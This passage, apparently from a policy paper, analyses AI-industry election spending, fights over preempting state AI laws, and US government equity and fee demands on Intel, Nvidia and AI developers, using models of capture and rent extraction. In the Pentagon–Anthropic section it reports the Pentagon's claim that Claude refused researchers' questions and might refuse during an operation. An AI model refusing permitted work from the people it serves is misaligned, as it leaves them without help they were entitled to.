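Wei and colleagues did their interviews in January and February 2024, before either network existed. They define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, and both parts are hard to establish. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which policies harm the public. Most didn't think that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had.

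Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI rules against their competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a company might have to spend a billion dollars to train a model.

Some of the experts interviewed also described what officials gain. One mentioned speaking invitations and other favours that fall below the thresholds in ethics rules. Another thought elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and a third said companies would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Wei and colleagues didn't try to measure these benefits. Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel of influence at the time, although another expected them to become one.

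In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim", and looked for them in 100 news articles. The researchers had come across 25 of the articles in their own reading. They found the other 75, all from Reuters, by searching for coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between late 2023 and early 2025. They counted 249 instances of these mechanisms. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

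The count depends heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from their own reading but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. The count also depends on the labellers' judgement. Two people labelled each article. Before discussing their differences, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

An instance also does not imply that a policy was captured. A company that publicly complains about unfair rules counts as "playing victim" whether or not any rule changes. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

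Several of their mechanisms would benefit an official, including political contributions, jobs in industry and shares in a regulated company. But they counted how often the articles reported these benefits, not how much the benefits were worth. Their definition of bribery covers both soliciting a payment and making one, so the count doesn't separate rent extraction from regulatory capture.

### The opposing committees

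Both networks rely on super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given it $25 million by the end of March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million.

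Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to support friendly candidates from both parties and attack critics. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* describes how the group copied Fairshake's practice of running advertisements about whatever voters cared about, even if the advertisements never mentioned the industry. Leading the Future also set up separate arms to spend on Democrats and Republicans, so that it would have allies whichever party won.

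Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First, which wants stricter oversight of AI. Anthropic, which had already opposed efforts to override state laws, pledged $20 million to the group in February 2026. Scripps News reported that Public First's advocacy arm had raised $80 million by late September, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that the money did not go towards elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

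Carson told Bloomberg that Leading the Future had been "the forcing function" for his group. He thought safety advocates had to respond once the AI industry tried to repeat what the crypto industry had done. His account is direct evidence that a rival's spending can lead the other side to spend, as de Figueiredo and Edwards found among telephone companies.

Meta concentrated on the states. It announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project, another committee. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, an anonymous online tracker, also links Meta to two committees that spent on races in Texas and Illinois. A later version of the tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), put Meta's spending by 22 June at only $1.9 million.

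The totals that committees announce are a poor guide to how much money they had. In April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A filing with the Federal Election Commission, or FEC (2026), shows that its main committee took in $25.2 million in the first quarter and had $51.1 million left at the end of March. By then, the committee had raised $75.5 million in total, according to Transformer's tracker. Pledges and donations to affiliated groups may account for the rest of the announced total.

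Public First's main committee was much smaller. In its FEC filing, it reported only $3.9 million in contributions for the first half of 2026, so most of the network's money must have gone through other organisations.

### The 2026 midterms

NDTV Profit published these figures shortly after the November elections, when two of the races that involved Leading the Future were still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
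|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The two undecided races could have raised Leading the Future's total to 43 at most. The spending figures are less certain. The $63 million figure comes from Public First itself. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found only $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Citation Needed, the newsletter behind that tracker, lists $37.3 million in independent spending by Leading the Future's network. The higher figures probably include overheads, issue advertising and spending on state races.

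The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. Leading the Future ran advertisements attacking him over his past work for Palantir, a contractor to the immigration authorities. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so it isn't clear that Leading the Future gained an ally by helping to defeat Bores.

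The committee's high success rate is weak evidence of influence, because many of its candidates would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found the same pattern at Fairshake, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that giving small amounts to likely winners rewards loyalty and makes a committee look more powerful than it is.

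Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge analysed FEC records and reported just before the vote that contested general election races had received only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending. The largest spending on such a race came later, when two committees close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

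AI was unpopular with voters by then. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

These results reflect several complaints. A voter who is angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on whether federal law should override New York's. Graham's defeat also cannot be attributed to AI alone, because Democrats did well across the country, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. But if AI now affects how people vote, politicians who do favours for a developer take a bigger risk than they would with Stigler's inattentive voters.

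### The dispute over state laws

An effect on policy would be easiest to see on preemption, because the camps disagree about it and Congress has considered several proposals. The Senate had already rejected the strongest proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, before the committees existed. It voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

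President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a statement that federal regulation could override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

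White House pressure may have affected state legislatures more than the law itself. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's Republican majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and the Senate never passed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later, the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

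Other states moved in different directions. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act, which xAI and the Justice Department were challenging in court. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

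In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise in Congress that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws.

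The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce their general laws and protect children.

After the election, Trahan instead proposed a "floor" that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, and she was considering going ahead without him. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime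 in AI", while CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said companies wanted a consistent national approach, not preemption for its own sake.

Between July 2025 and December 2026, the main proposals in Congress moved away from what Leading the Future wanted. This shift shouldn't be credited to Public First's money, because Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, which could explain the latest change without any lobbying.

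The lack of a federal law doesn't show that the two camps cancelled each other out either. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A bill to override state laws usually needs 60 votes too. A large enough minority of senators can therefore block either kind of bill without any lobby paying for it, whereas the bidding model assumes that opposed lobbies have to pay to keep a policy where it is.

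### Whether the spending fits the models

In the bidding model, a lobby promises money for a particular policy and pays only if it gets that policy. The super PACs instead spent their money before the winners could vote on anything, so Public First could not recover its $15 million when Bores lost. Backing a winner didn't guarantee the policy either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulations that the super PAC's funders opposed.

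An all-pay contest, in which the losers also pay, fits these facts better. But in the basic version of that model, the side that spends most always wins, whereas Public First's side lost the Bores primary after the group outspent its rival by almost two to one. A model in which spending only changes the odds of winning, like the one Kang used for energy legislation, is closer to what happened.

Spending also looks low compared with what the basic contest model predicts. If preemption were worth $1 billion to each side, and both knew it, the model would predict total spending of $1 billion. The two sides spent about $117 million on the midterms, and preemption wasn't their only concern. The stakes may be much higher than $1 billion. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI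 adoption, though the estimate rests on the trade group's own assumptions. In a contest where spending only changes each side's odds of winning, spending can stay low if an extra million dollars barely changes those odds.

More importantly for rent extraction, politicians receive little of this money. Suppose two candidates each value a seat at $2 million and have an even chance of winning it. A committee spends $3 million on advertisements and raises its candidate's chance to 60 per cent. On average, that candidate gains $200,000 and the other loses the same amount, while television stations and consultants get the $3 million. If the opposing camp spends another $3 million and brings the odds back to even, neither candidate has gained anything.

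In this example, disagreement doubles the spending but leaves politicians no better off as a group, whereas a regulator in the bidding model would have collected money from both camps. The advertisements are also a very inefficient way to reward an official, since the first committee spent $15 for every $1 of benefit to its candidate. Candidates may gain somewhat more if the advertisements save them from raising money themselves.

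Spending on safe seats is harder to explain as part of a contest, because helping a candidate who is going to win anyway hardly changes who sits in Congress. The committees presumably wanted something else, such as goodwill or a hearing. According to an earlier count by Citation Needed, Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, which would make sense for a group that wanted access to both parties. It also put $27.4 million into primaries, partly because it thought it could shape candidates' approach to AI policy there, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

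Election spending on AI policy could be bidding spread over several elections. Leading the Future finished the midterms with just over $20 million left and intends to spend again in 2028. A representative who votes as the group wants in 2027 might expect help the following year. Both sides would have a reason to keep to such an arrangement.

The committees may also have wanted to frighten politicians. An official at a group that favours tougher AI rules said that members of both parties were scared that the AI industry would repeat Fairshake's success. The same count by Citation Needed shows $8 million spent against Democrats, about as much as Leading the Future spent against Bores, and nothing against Republicans. If the attack on Bores persuaded other lawmakers to avoid AI safety, they lost from the lobby's threat and received nothing in return, as in Groll and O'Halloran's model.

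The threat seems weaker now. Bores said the spending against him had helped draw attention to AI. OpenAI employees objected after the primary, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The next Congress could provide a better test. If the committees are bidding for legislators' votes, a representative in a safe seat who votes against Leading the Future's position on the FRONTIER Act should lose its support in 2028, and one who switches to its side should gain it. If they are only trying to influence who wins elections, they should spend mainly on close races, and a single vote should affect their spending much less.

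Researchers would also have to look beyond super PACs to the benefits that officials can keep or control. They could test whether, after Public First entered the field, campaign donations rose more for members of the committees that handle AI bills than for similar members outside them. A larger rise would suggest that the dispute itself brings in money. Researchers could compare jobs after office and help with fundraising in the same way. They would also need to account for the positions members took before they received anything, because money that goes to people who already agreed with the donor may not have bought a decision.

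Some of the necessary records aren't public. Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future, doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Unless those companies reveal whom they paid, researchers can't rule out that some of the money reached people with influence over AI policy.

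## Government demands on AI developers

Little of the money that AI companies spent on the 2026 elections reached an official, but technology companies also dealt with the US government more directly. Between August 2025 and December 2026, the government took shares in Intel, charged other chip makers for permission to sell to China, blacklisted an AI developer and discussed owning part of several more. In McChesney's account of rent extraction, officials threaten a company, collect a payment and then drop the threat. Intel's case fits this sequence best. Nobody has reported a payment in the cases involving AI developers.

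### Intel's shares

Intel was counting on money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that provided about $52 billion to bring chip manufacturing to the United States. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, later sued the company's board and the Commerce Department. According to his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), the department agreed in November 2024 to pay Intel up to $7.8 billion as it built and modernised its factories. A separate award of about $3 billion was for making military chips. By the end of June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion and had asked for another $850 million that it had already earned.

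Intel's finance chief had called the agreement "ironclad". But in March 2025 President Trump told Congress that the CHIPS Act was "a horrible, horrible thing", and his administration held back the rest of the money while it renegotiated, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which summarises an investigation by WIRED. The two sides reached a deal in August:

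- On 7 August, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign immediately. Senator Tom Cotton had written to Intel's chairman two days earlier about Tan's investments in Chinese companies.
- On 11 August, Tan met Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the White House. Trump then praised him in public.
- On 18 August, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's finance chief that the government would release the grants in return for about a tenth of the company.
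- On 22 August, Intel's board approved the deal and the government announced it.

Shapiro warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the board could refuse, but that refusing would have consequences he couldn't predict. He also told Intel to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". These quotations come from internal Intel papers that the court unsealed in the lawsuit. A Los Angeles Times column, *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), calls the episode extortion. Primack (2026) adds in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that the benefits on offer included help with customers.

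Intel gave the government 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already won. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion and boasted that the United States had paid nothing for them. Intel's loss depends on whether it would have received the grants anyway. At Trump's valuation, Intel lost about $11 billion if it would have, and about $2.1 billion if it would not. At even odds, its expected loss was about $6.5 billion.

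The deal also benefited Intel. It released the company from most of its obligations under the 2024 agreement, as far as the law allowed, and the government promised to vote its shares as the board recommended, with few exceptions. Intel's share price rose by 5.5 per cent (Fortune, 2025), which suggests that investors didn't think Intel had simply given away a tenth of itself. They may have valued the certainty of the grants, or expected the government to bring in customers.

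The government may have had reasons other than rent extraction for taking shares in Intel. Senator Cotton's letter raised a security concern before Trump demanded anything, although giving the government shares did nothing about the Chinese investments of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued that taxpayers deserved equity for their money, and the administration has since applied this principle elsewhere. In May 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to give about $2 billion to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies in return for shares (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). The government therefore doesn't need to threaten most companies to get shares in return for grants, but the terms are easier to defend when officials announce them before the company has earned the money.

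Trump linked Tan's job to the shares, saying that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and "ended up giving us $10 billion". But neither Trump's posts after the meeting nor the letter that Tan shared with his board mentioned a stake. The call for Tan's resignation may have begun as a sincere demand that the administration later found useful. Shapiro's warning is much better evidence of a threat, because he tied it to the shares.

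Intel's lawyers reply that there was some negotiation and that the agreement made the remaining grants available immediately. The Commerce Department says the CHIPS Act allows such transactions. The department moved the case from a Delaware court to a federal one in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026), and a judge will hear it on 10 December (Stan, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, 2026). In an article republished by the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Pentagon official welcomed the suit because Congress seemed unable to challenge the government's reading of the law.

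The government's power in this deal came from its control over money that Intel needed, and disagreement among companies played little part. None of these accounts describes a rival offering the government something in return for withholding Intel's grants. McChesney's theory of threats therefore explains the case better than the bidding model does.

### Fees on chip sales to China

The administration also charged for permission to export AI chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from selling its H20 chips to China so that it could resume exporting them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*. In December 2025, the government set a fee of 25 per cent for the more advanced H200. Nvidia's rival AMD also agreed to share revenue from China.

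In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security made revenue-sharing a licensing rule. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* puts the government's expected share at 15 to 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent others report for the H200.

The government first restricted chip exports to China, and the companies then agreed to pay in return for relief. The restriction wasn't necessarily a pretext for a fee, because its purpose was to keep advanced computing from China. The fee is harder to justify on security grounds, since Nvidia paying Washington 25 per cent of a chip's price doesn't make the chip less useful to the Chinese military.

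A fee could still make sense if officials thought the danger was modest. Suppose Nvidia sells $1 billion worth of chips and the government collects $250 million. If officials value the harm to national security at $100 million, the government comes out $150 million ahead. If they value it at $400 million, the government comes out $150 million behind. Officials haven't published such a valuation, so researchers can't say whether the fees brought a net gain.

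Paisner has also sued Nvidia's directors over the fees. Nvidia's lawyers say the company only confirmed that it would follow federal regulations. A published rule leaves officials less room to bargain than a private deal does, but they still decide applications case by case.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, but Anthropic refused and insisted on contractual limits. On 3 March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk under two laws. This allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of its own work and its contractors' work.

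The courts disagreed about whether he could do this. In August, a federal judge in California rejected the designation under one of the laws and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which covers the same risk from "any person".

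The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's security argument. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's model, Claude, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority also found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic had rejected a contract term, not because it had spoken publicly about AI safety. The California judge had reached the opposite conclusion about the same events.

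Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's decision. Government contractors that relied on Anthropic's models still faced legal risk in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

McChesney's sequence stopped after the threat in this case, since Anthropic didn't give in and the Pentagon didn't relent. The Pentagon also wanted fewer restrictions on a product it was buying, which is not a rent if officials needed that change to do their work. But an ordinary customer would have bought from someone else, while the blacklisting also put pressure on Anthropic's other customers.

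The case may matter more for its effect on other developers. They have now seen that the government will punish a refusal, which makes its next threat more credible. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation of Supply-Chain* warns that the ruling could let agencies exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. There is no evidence that Hegseth had other companies in mind.

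### Restrictions on new models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, over concerns that they lacked proper safeguards. It lifted the controls later that month, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Straight Arrow News described an order to cut off foreign access, but Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a* says that Anthropic had to block all access until it received permission to restore it.

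OpenAI faced a milder restriction around the same time. The administration asked it to limit a preview of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, and OpenAI did so. Trump had also signed an executive order in June asking developers to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

Security is a plausible reason for the government's actions. Both Anthropic and OpenAI faced restrictions, so the government wasn't only punishing the company that had defied the Pentagon. Semafor reported that Anthropic discussed the controls with senior officials, including the director of the government's AI testing centre. If Anthropic improved its safeguards afterwards, the department had a good reason to lift the controls, but the public accounts don't explain what changed.

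These accounts mention no payment either. A source told Reuters in early July, after the controls had ended, that Anthropic and the White House had never discussed a government stake. The department therefore imposed and removed the controls without any known payment. It could have received something less visible than shares, such as a promise about future models, but a promise that made the models safer would not be a rent.

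Semafor's reporter suggested that the controls could be a step towards government shares in AI companies. This is conceivable because Trump put Lutnick in charge of the controls, and Lutnick had already negotiated government stakes in other companies. Someone with both jobs could easily connect them without saying so, though nobody has shown that Lutnick did.

### Talks about shares in AI developers

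Thubron reports in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea of government shares with Trump in 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American a share of the growth from AI. Trump confirmed on 5 June that he was considering a plan in which "pieces" of AI companies "could be given to the American public".

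By early July, the Financial Times had reported that Altman had suggested giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI. According to Engadget, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta would each have to give a similar stake. The talks were at an early stage, and Congress would have to approve any deal.

Most of the industry showed little interest. Semafor reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea in June. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he hadn't discussed it with the White House. Anthropic mentioned sovereign wealth funds and investment accounts for citizens in its policy framework, but that isn't an offer of shares.

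OpenAI could have several reasons for its proposal:

- A fair public return. Critics of the companies and OpenAI itself both argue that the public should share in AI's profits. OpenAI's proposal included people who own no shares.
- Favour with the government. Altman reportedly wanted to remove political obstacles to OpenAI's plans. An offer that depends on reluctant rivals is a cheap way to appear generous, and one AI lobbyist told Semafor that no company would make a real effort to carry out the idea.
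- Protection against something worse. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If there were a 10 per cent chance of that happening, the expected loss would be 5 per cent of the company, the same as Altman's reported offer. Altman also spoke to Sanders.
- A burden on rivals. Suppose that OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, and that a competitor is worth $3 trillion but gets only a third of its value from AI. If each gives up 5 per cent of the whole company, OpenAI gives $50 billion and the competitor gives $150 billion for an AI business of the same size.

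All of these could have contributed, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each one mattered. Altman had raised the idea the year before the administration made its request about GPT-5.6, so the request can't have been the origin of the idea, but it could have made him more eager to reach a deal.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought AI companies were unlikely to pay dividends for a very long time, so households might receive nothing from a fund that held the companies' shares. He also said the companies' high valuations would make stakes expensive for the government to buy. The government would avoid that cost if the companies gave it shares, but their other shareholders would then have a reason to object, as Intel's shareholders did.

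### Whether the split helped the government

The bidding model predicts that the government would gain from a split if developers tried to outbid one another. OpenAI instead made its offer conditional on rivals matching it. This gives each rival a veto, so the more they disagree, the less the government receives. A company trying to buy an advantage over Anthropic or Google would be unlikely to ask them to pay the same price and receive the same treatment.

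The government could get more from separate deals, in which it awards a contract or an export permission to whichever developer offers more. If every developer must give the same shares to a common fund and none gets an advantage, they will contribute only to avoid a threat or to earn general goodwill.

The restrictions in June don't clearly show that the government rewarded cooperation. Anthropic wasn't discussing a stake and received an order to block its models, while OpenAI had offered one and received a request. But the order may have reflected a difference between the models or the aftermath of the Pentagon dispute. The department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models without receiving shares, and there are no reports that Microsoft or Meta suffered for their lack of interest.

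The government was divided too. Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for individual Americans, while Lutnick preferred something like a sovereign wealth fund. Their disagreement gave developers a reason to wait, since they couldn't know what they would be contributing to. It also shows why officials may care about money they can't keep. A fund lets its managers choose where to invest, while putting shares in individual accounts leaves officials less to decide but earns them gratitude from more voters.

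On the evidence so far, the split among developers delayed any deal but didn't increase what they would have to concede to the government. This is only a weak test of the bidding model, because the government never publicly offered one developer something it would deny to the others.

### The accord and the Nvidia proposal

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit.

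Trump gained public credit for the accord, and the companies may have hoped that it would make binding rules less likely, so both sides could have wanted it without any threat. Anthropic signed four days after it lost its appeal against the Pentagon, but five other companies signed on the same day, so the timing is weak evidence that Anthropic signed because it had lost.

Nvidia's Huang stepped down on 12 November over a scandal that raised security concerns, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump personally intervened, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. The next day, Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the company. By 1 December, White House officials were telling Semafor that people should take the idea seriously, though Trump hadn't yet raised it with Nvidia.

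If Trump does ask Nvidia for shares in return for his favour, he will have done the favour first. Primack argues that this gives him a different kind of leverage than he had over Intel, because Huang now owes him his job. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that the government has given Nvidia no grants comparable to Intel's, so it isn't clear how a deal would work. Trump has said that he would have "loved" to take a stake but worried about the legal issues.

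### Gains to the treasury and gains to officials

The government's Intel shares were worth $61.7 billion at their peak on 30 June 2026 and $27.1 billion on 1 December, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even the lower figure is far above the $8.9 billion in grants. Taxpayers have so far gained from the deal, which supports Lutnick's argument about a public return but doesn't settle whether the government should have threatened Intel to get it.

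Officials benefit from these deals in other ways. Trump often mentions the rise in Intel's share price, so he evidently sees some political value in it. The officials who negotiate the deals also gain influence, because without common rules each has more discretion over which companies to help. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, whose analyst Tad DeHaven says the administration built this portfolio without congressional approval. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* quotes an expert who complains that there are "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer".

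Officials gain less from discretion when someone checks how they use it. Democrats in Congress have asked for documents on several of the government's ownership stakes because they worry that ownership will influence permits and other regulatory decisions. DeHaven expects them to investigate further when they control Congress in 2027.

A president can also gain personally. Trump owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to financial disclosures cited by CBS News. Nvidia's share price rose by more than 3 per cent before trading opened on 1 December, after the report about a government stake. A lasting rise of 3 per cent would add $1.5 million to a $50 million holding, without any payment from Nvidia. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments independently and that his support for Huang was not a conflict of interest.

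Months before advising Intel on the share deal, the law firm Skadden promised $100 million of free legal work for the government and for causes the government approved. Paisner's complaint presents this as both a conflict of interest and the result of a similar shakedown. Free work for a government department saves public money, but the president can also use free work as a benefit to distribute to causes he chooses.

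### What the order of events can establish

| Case | Threat or restriction | Payment | Relief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | Government withheld grants and warned of "consequences" | 9.9% of Intel's shares | Grants released |
| Chip sales to China, 2025–26 | Export restrictions | 15%, later 25%, of revenue | Permission to sell |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Blacklisting after Anthropic refused a contract term | None reported | None from the Pentagon |
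| Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | Export controls | None reported | Controls lifted the same month |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Request to limit the release | None reported; OpenAI had already proposed government shares | No reported link to the proposal |
| Shares in AI developers, 2025–26 | No explicit threat reported | None; OpenAI made a conditional offer | None reported |
| Accord, September 2026 | No explicit threat reported | Public pledge | None reported |

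The full sequence appears only in the two cases that involve chip makers. In both, the company wanted something specific that the government could grant as soon as the company agreed to pay. The AI developers wanted something less definite, such as freedom to release future models, which an official can't grant in a single transaction.

The order of events can rule out some explanations, as it does for the origin of OpenAI's proposal, but it can't show why an official acted. A sincere regulator would also impose a restriction, obtain a concession and lift the restriction. And some concessions will follow threats by chance, just as some bills die soon after a donation.

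The evidence on Intel is stronger because it includes a record of what an official said in private. That record became public only because Paisner used a shareholder's right to inspect the company's papers and then went to court. For the June restrictions, reporters have relied mostly on unnamed people who knew about the talks. Threats that worked perfectly might leave no record, so the absence of reported payments doesn't prove that AI developers gave nothing.

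Future releases could provide a fairer test. If security is the government's real concern, it should treat two developers alike when their models have similar safety results, even if only one has given it shares. If the developer that gave shares regularly gets permission sooner, the difference would be much harder to explain without extraction.

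## Rules and institutions that change what a regulator can collect

To collect a rent, an official needs a decision they can sell, a company that cares about it, and a way to receive payment. Lawmakers can limit each of these, but most of the methods also make regulation slower, weaker or easier to capture.

### Fixed rules and capped fines

Fixed rules leave officials with fewer decisions to sell. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An official can't offer to exempt a developer above the revenue threshold or threaten a smaller one with the full set of duties.

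Fines usually involve more discretion. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission sets the amount based on the violation's seriousness and duration, so a corrupt official who controlled the decision could offer a discount of up to €600 million. If the law instead set a range of €100 million to €150 million for that violation, the official could offer at most €50 million off without pretending there was no violation.

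However, a narrow range can fail to deter violations. A company that could save €400 million by breaking the rule would break it and pay the €150 million. Illinois has a much narrower range, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. That leaves the regulator very little leniency to sell, but $1 million is only 0.005 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion.

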